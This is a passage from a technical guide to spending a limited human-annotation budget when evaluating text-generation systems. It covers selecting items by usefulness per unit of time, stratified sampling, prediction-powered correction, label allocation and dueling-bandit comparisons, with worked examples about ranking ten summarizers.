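The remedy is to compare usefulness per unit of time. An item with usefulness 0.06 that takes 60 seconds gives 0.001 per second, while one with usefulness 0.04 that takes 20 seconds gives 0.002. Zouhar and colleagues estimated each item's time from the length of its source text and looked for the set of items within the budget that had the highest total usefulness.

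With this adjustment, the five rules reached accuracies of 94.4% to 94.8%. But taking time into account also raised the accuracy of random selection by 2.3 points, to 93.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting more short items into the budget, and choosing informative ones added less than a point. When only source texts were available, the rules reached 93.7% to 94.3%, close to random selection.

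Newer simulations show the same pattern. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) used 290,000 human evaluations from WMT competitions between 2023 and 2025. They measured results with a version of Kendall's tau that gives the leading systems more weight. When all systems got equal numbers of judgments, putting hard items first raised tau only from 0.924 to 0.928, and ordering items by difficulty per unit of time raised it to 0.942.

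Combining the time-adjusted order with extra judgments for the leading systems raised it to 0.962. WMT26 has since used this kind of adaptive allocation for its live human evaluation.

Favouring short items can also bias the comparison, because a system that does badly only on long articles will look better than it is.

### Constrained active sampling

The methods so far look for items that separate the systems. Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Random*, instead look for items that represent the whole pool, and they use people's scores from each round to choose the next. Suppose the organisation wants to label 150 of its 300 articles in five rounds of 30. *Constrained active sampling* works as follows:

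1. An automatic metric scores the summaries of every article, and the evaluator ranks the articles by these scores.
2. The evaluator cuts the ranking into 30 buckets of ten articles each, so that the sample will cover every level of quality.
3. The first article in each bucket is the default choice. If its summaries share too many two-word sequences with those of articles already chosen, the evaluator takes the nearest article in the bucket that is not redundant. If all ten are redundant, the least redundant one goes in.
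4. People rate the summaries of the 30 chosen articles.
5. A *learner*, a statistical model trained on all the ratings so far, predicts the human scores of the other 270 articles from eight automatic metrics. The evaluator ranks these articles again and returns to step 2, now with buckets of nine.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on 44 sets of human scores from 16 datasets, labelling half of each. The system rankings from these halves had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the full-pool rankings, compared with 0.68 for random sampling. The method found the best system in 93% of cases, and random sampling did so in 76%.

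Kendall's tau is very coarse when there are few systems. With three systems it can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by 0.67, compared with 0.33 for four systems. Ten of the 44 results come from datasets with three systems, and on one of these, three random samples scored 0.33, −1 and 1. Such datasets add a lot of noise, but they don't explain the difference, because the averages without them are still 0.80 and 0.67.

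A more serious problem is that the method is sensitive to its settings. With four equal rounds instead of five, the correlation was 0.76, and with six it was 0.72. Changing the metric used in the first round gave values from 0.64 to 0.79. The three random samples averaged between 0.61 and 0.75, so many versions of the method did no better than the best of them. Ruan and colleagues chose their settings on separate datasets, which is good practice, but there is no obvious reason why five rounds should be so much better than four or six.

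Other results are also less favourable to constrained active sampling. Ruan and colleagues report in their appendix that half the data preserved 60.3% of the significant differences between systems when chosen by this method and 59.9% when chosen at random. When Zouhar and colleagues ran the method on WMT23, its accuracy was 91.2%, slightly below the 91.6% of random selection.

The method also requires people to finish each round before the next can begin, which is difficult if an outside company does the labelling. Ruan and colleagues warn that it may not suit samples of fewer than about 50 items, because the learner has too little to learn from.

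They argue that a fixed procedure stops researchers from drawing random samples until a favourite system comes first, which holds even if the procedure isn't more accurate. Five random samples produced different rankings in 87.5% of their datasets. In their survey, 39% of the papers that labelled a subset didn't report how they had chosen it. Publishing the random seed and the list of items before collecting any labels is a simpler protection.

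### Adaptive tests

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use item response theory to choose items separately for each system, as computerised exams do for students. They first estimate every item's difficulty from the scores of earlier systems. After each new score, they update their estimate of the system's ability and choose the item with the most information, which in their model is proportional to

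predicted score × (1 − predicted score)

This is 0.25 for an item on which the system is expected to score 0.5, but 0.09 for one on which it is expected to score 0.9. Testing continues only for systems whose order relative to a neighbour in the ranking is still uncertain. It stops when the order of every neighbouring pair is clear or the budget runs out.

Across nine combinations of a dataset and an automatic score, the method used about 20 items per system, and its rankings had a mean tau of 0.75 with the full ranking. Random items gave 0.62, and a fixed set of the most discriminating items gave 0.71. The method classed about half of all pairs as ties, twice the true share, but 99% of the winners it identified were correct.

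These experiments all used automatic scores, and starting would be harder with human evaluation. Balkır and colleagues needed full results from 17 earlier systems to estimate difficulty, and they calculate that this initial work saves effort overall only after about 70 further evaluations. Paying people for that many labels would defeat the purpose. Estimating difficulty from automatic scores is affordable, but then the choice of items again depends on the metric.

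### How chosen items can mislead

Choosing items by agreement can reproduce the metric's mistakes even when every human judgment is correct. Suppose annotators would prefer system B's summary for 180 of 300 articles and system A's for the other 120, but the metric is biased towards A. It scores A higher on 108 of the 120 articles where A is better and on 72 of the 180 where B is better. A therefore wins on 180 of the 300 articles under the metric, which ranks it first.

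The agreement rule then picks from those 180 articles. Annotators prefer A on 108 of them, or 60%, so A wins the human evaluation, even though annotators would prefer B on 60% of the full pool. Labelling more of the chosen articles would not correct this result and would make it look more certain.

Tests on WMT23 suggest that imperfect scores limit this rule's accuracy. When Zouhar and colleagues calculated agreement from people's own scores, which an evaluator would not have in advance, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.2%. They also drew 1,000 random subsets and kept the one that best reproduced MetricX-23's ranking of the systems. That subset's accuracy against the human ranking was 91.7%, almost the same as a single random subset's.

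A metric can also miss a type of fault completely. If it doesn't detect invented figures, articles that lead systems to invent them will look easy, and the low-average rule will leave those articles out. The evaluation then misses the fault the organisation cares about most. One protection is to require a minimum number of items of each kind, such as articles full of statistics. *TACTICS* (2026) does this for translation with a sample that covers even rare categories of text while matching the whole collection in composition and difficulty.

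Choosing items that one system handles badly can bias the comparison against that system. Suppose systems A and B each write a bad summary for 30 of the 300 articles, but not for the same ones. If the organisation looks for hard articles using only A's summaries, it will select A's 30 failures, and B will look far better although the two are equally reliable. This could easily happen with translation. Proietti and colleagues found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.22 between how difficult texts were for different translators, human or machine.

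The same bias can arise when a difficulty predictor is trained on the outputs of a system being tested. Zouhar and colleagues advise against selecting items by low average score because of this bias and because hard items take longer to judge.

Items that separated earlier systems may also fail to separate new ones. Balkır and colleagues chose a fixed set of items using systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then used it to rank three systems from other developers. The ranking was perfect in five of nine tests. But on two tests that used the question-answering dataset TruthfulQA, tau was −0.27 and −0.33, so the order was closer to reversed than correct, and an evaluator could not have known this from the results. Choosing items adaptively gave tau values of 0.57 and 0.87. These figures are rough because they come from only three systems, but they are a reason to check that articles selected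 with earlier summarizers still separate new ones before reusing them.

One subset of items may not suit every facet. On the summarization data, choosing items with item response theory raised accuracy for fluency from 90.2% to 93.1% but lowered it for relevance from 94.0% to 93.3%. The articles that lead systems to write clumsy sentences are not always the ones that lead them to leave things out. An evaluator can choose items for the facet that matters most, or split the budget and choose a separate set for each facet.

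### What chosen items do to averages and significance tests

Averages on chosen items don't estimate a system's typical quality. On WMT23, the average error in a system's mean score was 0.008 with random items and between 0.028 and 0.055 with chosen ones. The organisation therefore can't use these averages to check whether 95% of a system's summaries are free of unsupported statements. For that it needs to sample articles at random, either from the whole set or within groups that have similar automatic scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests the grouped method, which can keep averages unbiased.

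Selecting items this way also affects significance tests. The agreement rule divided the WMT23 systems into 3.68 significantly different groups on average, compared with 2.62 for random selection. Zouhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets organisers make more claims. But an ordinary significance test assumes that the items are a random sample. If the evaluator picked items because an automatic score put A above B on them, a significant lead for A may not hold for articles in general. Some of the extra groups may be real, but the evaluator can't tell how many from the number of groups.

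Comparisons between systems are even less reliable when people judge the systems on different items. Suppose people judge system A on a hard article (0.5) and an easy one (0.9), and system B only on the hard one (0.6). A has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, although B did better on the article they share. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues correct for this by estimating each item's difficulty and each system's quality together, as in the earlier model of a rating. B beat A by 0.1 on the hard article, so the model predicts that B would score 1.0 on the easy one. That gives B an average of 0.8 over both articles, above A's 0.7. The correction assumes that an item is equally hard for every system, which is only roughly true. It is unnecessary if people judge every system on the same items.

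### Improving on one random draw

Random samples are usually good, and the main risk is occasionally drawing a very bad one. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found this pattern across 70 automatically scored benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, random subsets misestimated systems' scores by an average of 3.47 percentage points, slightly less than the 3.65 for TinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory.

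Their own method reduced the error to 2.92. It draws many random subsets, checks how a few test systems score on each, and keeps the subset where those scores are closest to the averages over a larger pool. The organisation could do the same with its automatic scores by drawing 1,000 random sets of 100 articles and keeping the set on which the ten summarizers' average scores are closest to their averages on all 300. This would avoid the least representative sets without deliberately favouring hard articles or the system that the metric scores highest.

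However, it may improve the ranking less than the scores. Much of the error that Ling and colleagues describe comes from subsets that are too easy or too hard for every system. Such a subset raises or lowers all the averages together, which matters for a pass mark but does not change the order of the systems.

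## Sampling items and correcting estimates with automatic scores

Choosing the items that best separate the systems distorts the systems' averages, because those items aren't typical. Automatic scores can also save labels without this distortion. The evaluator can group items with similar scores and label a random sample from each group, or label a random sample of all the items and then use the scores to adjust the estimated average. Both methods estimate the average human rating, so bias in the automatic scores doesn't bias the estimate. If the scores are poor, the evaluator saves fewer labels.

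### The two estimators

The first method is *stratified sampling*. Its estimate is

stratified average = sum over groups of (group's share of all items × average human score of its labelled items)

Suppose the organisation wants to know what share of one system's 300 summaries people would accept. A model judge gives 200 of them high scores and 100 low scores. People label 40 of the high-scoring summaries and accept 90%, then label 20 of the low-scoring ones and accept 40%. The estimate is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 73%. The judge's scores determine the groups, and the acceptance rate in each group comes only from human labels.

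The second method is *prediction-powered inference*. Its estimate is

corrected average = human average on labelled items + b × (automatic average on all items − automatic average on labelled items)

Suppose people label 60 randomly chosen summaries and accept 78%. The judge accepts 90% of the same 60 but only 85% of all 300, so the sample probably has a higher share of good summaries than the full set. If b is 1, the estimate falls to 78 + (85 − 90) = 73%. Subtracting 12 points from the judge's 85% gives the same result, where 12 points is the gap between the judge's and people's acceptance rates on the labelled summaries.

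The coefficient b controls the strength of the correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the automatic scores. The best value is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from automatic ones. Any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, but fitting b to the same human labels used in the estimate adds some noise and possibly a small bias.

### Why the savings overlap

Suppose the judge splits the articles into two equal groups. People prefer system A to system B on 20% of the articles in the first group and 80% in the second, so A's overall win rate is 50%. With n labels drawn at random from a large pool, the estimated win rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n. Within either group, a single judgment has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the evaluator takes half the labels from each group, the variance of the estimate is 0.16/n, which is 36% lower.

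The evaluator could instead sample items at random and correct the estimate using a score of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. This score has a correlation of 0.6 with people's choices. The best correction reduces the variance by the square of the correlation, again 36%.

Both methods remove the error that arises when a random sample has too many articles from one group. Suppose a random sample of 100 articles has 45 from the first group and 55 from the second. At the rates above, people prefer A on 9 + 44 = 53 of them. The best b is 0.6, so the correction subtracts 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.03 from 0.53, which gives 50%. A stratified sample would have had 50 articles from each group, leaving no imbalance to correct. Using both methods therefore saves 36%, not the 59% that two independent savings would give.

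A correction can improve on stratification alone only if scores vary within the groups and help predict people's answers there. The more groups the evaluator makes, the less the scores vary within each one.

### How much a correction adds in practice

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* measured this overlap on real labels. It used three datasets of preferences between chatbot answers: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). It also used AttributedQA, in which 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions and people judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Two language models scored the preference pairs, reading each pair in both orders. The automatic scores for AttributedQA came from AutoAIS.

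People had already labelled every item. The researchers hid these labels, revealed only the ones each method selected, and compared the method's estimate with the average over all items. They repeated this thousands of times, and in most tests they allowed enough labels to cover a quarter of the items.

On the preference data, they ran eight tests with different combinations of judge and target. Stratifying into ten groups reduced the mean squared error by 7–38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. Correcting an unstratified sample reduced it by almost the same amount, 5–38%, as the two-group example would suggest. Stratification helped the question-answering estimates more, reducing their error by 32–66% with only 50 labels per system. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the scores and not from the grouping itself.

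The researchers then added a correction to the stratified samples. To find the limit of a linear correction, they calculated the best coefficients from all the human labels, which an evaluator would never have. Even with these coefficients, the correction removed only 1.00–5.27% more error across the eight preference tests and the 19 question-answering systems.

Coefficients fitted to the labelled sample did worse. On the preference data, the most stable version increased the error by 0.1–0.5%. For the question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.4% increase. Fitting a separate coefficient in each of the ten groups increased the error by 3–9% on the preference data, because each fit had few labels. When the budget covered 5% of the items, the increase was 30–106%.

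Too many groups can also increase the error. HelpSteer3 has four types of task, so ten groups per type makes 40. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups got only two labels each, and five groups per type gave a slightly lower error.

### Giving uncertain groups more labels

The stratified samples so far were *proportional*, meaning that a group with 10% of the items got 10% of the labels. It is more efficient to take extra labels where people's answers vary most. The best allocation, which statisticians call *Neyman allocation*, is

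labels for a group ∝ group's share of the items × standard deviation of human scores in the group

Suppose we have 100 labels to divide between two equal-sized groups of summaries. People accept 50% of the summaries in the first group and 98% in the second, so the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.14. The best split is 78 labels for the first group and 22 for the second. The variance of the estimated overall acceptance rate is then 24% lower than with an even split.

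The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance and may have to infer them from the judge's confidence. Suppose the judge predicts that people will accept 98% of the second group, but they accept only 77%. The standard deviation there is then 0.42, and the 78–22 split gives a variance 32% higher than an even split would, because the evaluator relied on the judge's confidence and assigned fewer labels to a group where people's answers vary a lot.

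Allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest reduction, people gave identical labels within each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so labels there were mostly wasted. For the system with the largest increase, the judge was almost certain about the highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, even though people had rejected 23% of its answers.

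On the preference data, this allocation reduced the error by 3% and 7% for HelpSteer3 but elsewhere made little difference or increased the error slightly. Making the judges more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less confident reduced it in 20. An evaluator who uses a judge's uncertainty should therefore let it change the allocation only moderately.

One moderate version allocated a fifth of the labels proportionally and the rest by the judge's uncertainty. It had lower error than proportional sampling for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems.

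### Pilots and active sampling

An evaluator can also label a pilot sample first to learn where people's answers vary. In the tests, the researchers spent about a fifth of the budget on a pilot, used it to allocate the remaining labels, and averaged all the labels in each group. This gave a lower error than proportional sampling for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the moderate rule, which ignored the pilot results, did better for all 19.

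Averaging the pilot labels with the later ones can also introduce bias. Suppose people would accept 90% of the summaries in a group, but all the pilot labels happen to be acceptances. The group looks uniform, so the evaluator collects few additional labels there, and the pilot labels keep a large weight in the average. If the pilot contains a rejection, the evaluator collects more labels and the rejection has less influence. Over many repetitions, the group's estimated acceptance rate is therefore too high on average. In the tests, this bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one system.

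Averaging the pilot's allocation and the moderate rule's worked better. The error was lower than with the moderate rule alone for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, but in only one of the eight preference tests. Even for the question-answering systems, the method understated its uncertainty, as intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time.

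*Active statistical inference* makes the decision for each item separately. An item has a higher probability of being labelled when the judge is uncertain about it. The estimate is

active average = average over all items of [automatic score + (human score − automatic score) / probability of labelling]

where the second term is zero for items that people don't label. An item with a 20% chance of being labelled stands in for five similar items, so its error counts five times. This weighting keeps the average unbiased although people label more of the uncertain items.

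The researchers tested a version of the active method that uses a pilot to decide how far to trust the judge's uncertainty. With a budget of 250 labels, it had a lower error for 18 of the 19 systems than a uniform control, which used the same pilot and correction but gave all the remaining items an equal chance of being labelled. However, it did better than plain stratification for only four systems. A simpler active method, with no pilot, did better than stratification for seven.

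The first comparison shows that choosing uncertain items improves this method, but the second shows that an evaluator who already has the scores would usually do better to stratify. The active method with a pilot controlled the number of labels only on average and used more than 250 in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the number of labels actually used didn't change either count.

### How better averages can produce a worse ranking

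Allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty gave more accurate averages than proportional sampling for most of the 19 systems, but was worse at finding the best one. With 250 labels per system, it picked the true best system in 97.21% of runs, compared with 99.07% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, it picked the wrong system in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1%.

Part of the reason is that a ranking depends on the differences between systems. The error in a difference has the variance

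variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, as they do when people label both systems' answers to the same hard questions. Suppose each system's average has a variance of 4 and the covariance is 2. The difference has a variance of 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 4. A new allocation that lowers each variance to 3.5 and the covariance to 1 makes both averages more precise but raises the variance of the difference to 3.5 + 3.5 − 2 × 1 = 5.

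In the tests, each system had its own groups, but all the systems drew questions from one shared random order, so they had many labelled questions in common. Uneven allocation reduced the covariance between systems, and this reduction accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences.

Lost covariance was a minor factor in the choice of the best system, though. It explained only about 9% and 22% of the increase in the comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals. Most of the rest probably came from the best system's own average, because the judge was overconfident about that system's answers and the uneven allocation increased the error in its average by 51%. An allocation that reduces the error for most systems can still make the best one harder to identify.

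Proportional sampling found the best system in 99.07% of runs when the systems shared questions, and in 98.04% when each system had its own random order of questions. Sharing questions needed no extra labels.

A related method, *prediction-powered ranking*, combines people's pairwise comparisons with a model's to quantify the uncertainty in each system's rank.

### Correcting the difference between two systems

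If the goal is to compare two systems, the evaluator can correct the difference between them directly. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this for machine translation. For each labelled item, they take the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. Their estimate is

corrected difference = average human difference on labelled items + b × (average automatic difference on unlabelled items − average automatic difference on labelled items)

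With the best value of b, the share of human labels saved is

saving = r² × unlabelled items / all items

where r is the correlation between the human differences and the automatic differences. If r is 0.4 and most items are unlabelled, the saving is about 16%. If the organisation labels 75 of its 300 articles, the saving is 0.16 × 225/300, or 12%. It could get closer to 16% by running both systems on more articles of the same kind and scoring the summaries automatically.

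Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. They calculated it for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six datasets from the WMT competitions. The best metric's ratio was 0.19 for English to Chinese in 2023 and 0.16 for English to German in 2022, but only 0.09 for Chinese to English in 2022. Even a leading metric of the time would have replaced less than a fifth of the human labels. BLEU would have saved at most 1.3% of them in these three cases.

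A metric that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many labels. For Chinese to English, one version of MetricX had the highest correlation of any metric with people's average scores for the systems (0.984), but a saving ratio of only 0.064. COMET-22 had a lower correlation (0.942) and a higher saving ratio (0.093). The correction needs a metric whose scores show which items one system did better on, and a metric can get the averages right without doing this.

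The ratio also ignores the sign of the correlation. A metric that consistently scored the worse translation higher would still save labels, because b would be negative. An evaluator who estimates the ratio from few labels will overstate it. With 20 labels, even a useless metric has an average r² of about 0.05 by chance.

#### Paired and unpaired designs

In a *paired* design, people judge both systems on the same items. In an *unpaired* design, they judge each system on different ones. Gao and colleagues calculated how much an unpaired design would increase the variance of the estimated difference between systems:

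| Dataset | Increase with human labels only | Increase with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 128% | 111% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 181% | 167% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 128% | 102% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 16% | 11% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 18% | 12% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% | 33% |

The paired design was better for nearly every pair of systems. Its advantage was smaller with a correction because pairing and correcting remove some of the same variation. Metric scores can reflect how hard an item is for every system, but a paired design has already cancelled that difficulty. For Chinese to English, metrics had an average correlation of 0.34 with people's scores for single systems and 0.17 with the differences between systems, and halving a correlation cuts the saving from the correction to a quarter.

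#### Tests with few labels

The correction needs more labels than its formula suggests, because the evaluator must estimate both the coefficient and the remaining variance. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 20 human labels and 800 unlabelled items. A standard test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in up to 12.3% of the simulations. The rate was still 10.4% when the data were normally distributed and the metric was good.

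A *permutation test* kept the rate close to 5%. The evaluator first has to subtract the average automatic difference from each item's automatic difference. The test then randomly keeps or reverses the signs of each item's human and automatic differences together, and recalculates the corrected difference. After many repetitions, the evaluator checks how often the random results are at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their averages. It detects real differences slightly less often than the standard test, but its results with small samples are more trustworthy.

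Relying on automatic scores alone is much riskier. For one language-model judge, 95% intervals calculated from its scores alone contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals based on the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

### When automatic scores cost money

The methods so far treat automatic scores as free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate what share of items the more expensive rater should label when both raters have a price. If every item has the same chance of being labelled, the best share is

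share labelled = √[(cost of automatic score / cost of human label) × E / (V − E)]

Here V is the variance of the human scores and E is the average squared difference between the automatic and human scores. If E is close to or above V, the automatic scores don't help and people should label every item.

If an automatic score costs one cent, a human label costs a dollar, V is 0.25 and E is 0.10, people should label about 8% of the items. A budget of $100 then pays for automatic scores on about 1,090 items and human labels on 89 of them, which gives the same precision as about $198 spent on human labels alone. The formula assumes that the evaluator can always get more items, so it wouldn't suit an organisation that has only 300 articles.

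Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule that makes an item's chance of being labelled by a person proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. People always label items above a certain level of uncertainty. Below that level, an item with an expected squared error of 0.16 is twice as likely to be labelled as one with 0.04.

On Chatbot Arena data, this rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate one model's win rate against another with a typical error of five percentage points. However, the expensive rater was itself a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it, so the result is little evidence of how many human labels an evaluator could save.

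The test on AttributedQA did use human labels. Combining them with the automatic judge's labels worked better than using human labels alone, but choosing which items people labelled was little better than having them label a fixed share at random. Choosing items by the judge's true errors would often have worked much better. The limitation was again the judge's poor estimates of its own uncertainty.

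### Estimating quality for particular kinds of article

An average over all articles may hide the fact that one summarizer is best for financial reports and another for sport. Estimating each of these results separately would need many more labels. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, reduce that number with *tensor factorization*, which describes every system, item and rater by a short list of numbers:

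quality of a system's output, as a rater sees it = sum over skills of (system's ability × item's demand for the skill × rater's sensitivity to it)

For example, suppose an article demands 0.8 of accuracy and 0.2 of style. System A has abilities of 1.0 in accuracy and 0.5 in style, and system B has 0.5 and 2.0. People have sensitivities of 1.5 to accuracy and 0.5 to style, so A gets 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.25 and B gets 0.80. A model judge with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1.5 gives A 0.55 and B 0.80. The judge ranks the systems in the opposite order from people, but its scores still contain information about each system's abilities.

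The evaluator first estimates the systems' abilities and the items' demands from plentiful automatic scores. The evaluator then holds these values fixed and uses a small set of human labels to estimate people's sensitivities and how they use the rating scale. The skills are whatever patterns the model finds in the scores, so they may not have a clear meaning such as accuracy or style.

Maia Polo and colleagues recovered the rankings of systems within prompt categories using as little as 10% of the human labels. They tested the method on one benchmark for image generation and two for text. The method also predicted average scores for new systems that people had not judged.

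This method relies more heavily on the judges than stratification or a correction does. If people care about invented figures but no judge's scores reflect them, the first stage can't identify which systems invent figures, and adding human labels in the second stage won't reveal it. The simplest confidence intervals also ignore uncertainty in the first stage's results, although Maia Polo and colleagues offer a bootstrap that accounts for it. The method is better suited to finding possible strengths and weaknesses to check with new human labels than to deciding whether a system is safe to publish.

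### A procedure to start from

If annotators rate ten summaries of each article on four facets, the organisation's 3,000 ratings will cover 75 of its 300 articles. It could choose and use them as follows:

1. Score all 3,000 summaries automatically and calculate the average score for each article.
2. Sort the articles by this average and divide them into five groups of 60.
3. Draw 15 articles at random from each group, before anyone labels anything.
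4. Have one annotator rate all ten summaries of an article, and spread the articles evenly over the annotators.
5. Average each system's human ratings within each group, then combine the groups according to their share of the articles, which here is a fifth each.

This procedure adapts the one that *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* recommends, where each system had its own groups. Using the same groups for every system lets annotators rate all ten summaries of an article together. The disadvantage is that grouping by average score improves the estimates of the systems' averages more than it improves their ranking, because the difficulty of an article already cancels out when the same person rates every summary. If the organisation mainly wants to decide whether to replace its current summarizer with one particular rival, it should group articles by the difference between those two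 systems' automatic scores.

Five to ten groups worked well in the tests, but small budgets may need fewer. Two labels in a group are enough to calculate a variance, but not a reliable one. For one question-answering system with 100 labels in ten unevenly sampled groups, 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 86% of the time.

Before using a more complex method, the evaluator should check that it improves on the simple procedure, using earlier data that people have labelled in full. The evaluator can hide those labels, run each method with the planned budget, and compare the results. The data should come from similar articles, judges and annotation guidelines, and the evaluator should tune the method on one part and test it on another.

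| Addition | Check before using it |
|---|---|
| Correcting the stratified average | It lowers the error on the same labelled samples, with the coefficient fitted to those samples |
| Giving uncertain groups more labels | People's answers vary most where the judge is uncertain, and the method finds the best system at least as often |
| Using a pilot to allocate labels | It beats a fixed allocation when the pilot counts towards the budget, and its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time |
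| Choosing single items by the judge's uncertainty | It beats stratified sampling as well as uniform sampling, and it stays within the budget |
| Correcting the difference between two systems | The automatic differences correlate with the human ones, and a permutation test supports the result if there are few labels |

An organisation without earlier labels can't run these checks and should keep to the simple procedure. Buying a second set of labels just to choose a method could easily cost more than the method would save.

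## Choosing which pair of systems to compare next

An evaluator collecting pairwise preferences has to choose an article and two systems for each comparison. Comparing all pairs equally often is fair but requires many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k systems, which is 6 pairs for four systems, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty.

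If the organisation only wants the best of its ten summarizers, most of these comparisons help very little. The best one appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so an even split uses 80% of the budget on pairs that don't include it. Once both systems in a pair have clearly lost to some other system, their order can't affect the choice.

### Dueling bandits

*Dueling bandit* algorithms use earlier results to choose the next pair of systems to compare. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. Many of these algorithms keep an estimated win rate for each pair, with a range of plausible values around it, and choose pairs whose result could still change which system appears best.

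A simple version with four systems works in rounds. Each round adds 100 comparisons to every pair that still matters. After n comparisons, the range for a pair is its observed win rate plus or minus 1.88/√n. With six pairs and at most five checks on each, there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true win rate at every check. The results might look like this:

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
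|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58% (39–77) | 59% (46–72) | 60% (49–71) | 60% (51–69) |
| A over C | 64% (45–83) | 65% (52–78) | | |
| A over D | 74% (55–93) | | | |
| B over C | 60% (41–79) | 61% (48–74) | | |
| B over D | 71% (52–90) | | | |
| C over D | 62% (43–81) | | | |

After round 1, the whole range for A's win rate over D is above 50%, so D can't be the best system and drops out. C drops out after round 2. That leaves only A and B, and round 4 shows which is better. The evaluator has used 1,100 comparisons, whereas an even split across pairs would have needed 2,400 to compare A with B 400 times.

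RMED, one of the more efficient algorithms, can change which pair to compare after every vote. It estimates how likely each system is to beat all the others, picks a plausible winner, and pairs that system with the one most likely to beat it.

### The evidence for large savings

In the founding study of this approach for generated text, Mohankumar and Khapra tested 13 dueling bandit algorithms on 13 datasets of human judgments. The datasets covered translation, summarization, paraphrasing, grammar correction and text written from structured data, and each had 7 to 28 systems.

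They measured *annotation complexity*, the smallest number of human comparisons after which an algorithm names the true best system with 95% probability, however many more comparisons follow. In practice, they ran each algorithm 200 times and found the point after which at least 190 runs were right. RMED needed 80% fewer comparisons than an even split, on average over the datasets. These four show how much the saving varied:

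| Dataset | Systems | Even split | RMED | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-to-English translation, 2015 | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 40% |
| TL;DR summarization | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 80% |
| E2E data-to-text | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 94% |
| ParaBank paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 97% |

When Mohankumar and Khapra varied the number of ParaBank systems, the number of comparisons RMED needed grew in proportion to the number of systems, while the number needed when splitting comparisons evenly across pairs grew with the square of the number of systems.

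The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the algorithm. Interleaved Filtering needed more comparisons than an even split on 12 of the 13 datasets. Beat the Mean did better than RMED on the E2E and ParaBank data but needed more than a million comparisons on three other datasets.

Seven of the datasets had 9 to 13 systems, close to the organisation's ten. RMED needed fewer than 3,000 comparisons on five of them, and 4,047 and 9,364 on the other two. The organisation's budget would therefore probably be enough, but that depends on how close the best two summarizers are.

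These figures come from simulations that reused existing judgments. An even split needed 825,211 comparisons, but the ParaBank dataset contains only 151,148. In a real study the articles can run out. An algorithm that concentrates on two close summarizers may call for 1,000 comparisons between them when the organisation has only 300 articles, and judging the same articles again adds less information than judging new ones. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in judging search results. Each repeat of a comparison requires another independent assessor, so a usable algorithm has to limit repeats, and it also has to tolerate ties.

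An evaluator also can't use annotation complexity to decide when to stop, because calculating it requires knowing the true winner. After 1,162 comparisons of the TL;DR systems, RMED would probably have identified the winner, but an evaluator who didn't already know the answer couldn't have known that the result was correct.

### Letting automatic scores replace some votes

Mohankumar and Khapra also tried three ways of using an automatic metric to reduce the number of human votes:

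- *Random mixing* uses the metric's prediction instead of a human vote in a fixed share of comparisons, often 80%.
- *Uncertainty-aware selection* asks people only when the metric is unsure. The metric scores each pair 20 times with random parts of its network switched off, and people judge the pair if the predictions disagree enough.
- *Elimination* drops systems that the metric predicts will lose to too many others, before people judge anything.

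Random mixing reduced the number of human annotations RMED needed by 70–73%, depending on the metric. Combining the other two methods reduced it by 89% with the better metric, on top of the 80% saved by choosing which pairs to compare. On the E2E data, the number of human comparisons fell from 3,753 to 40.

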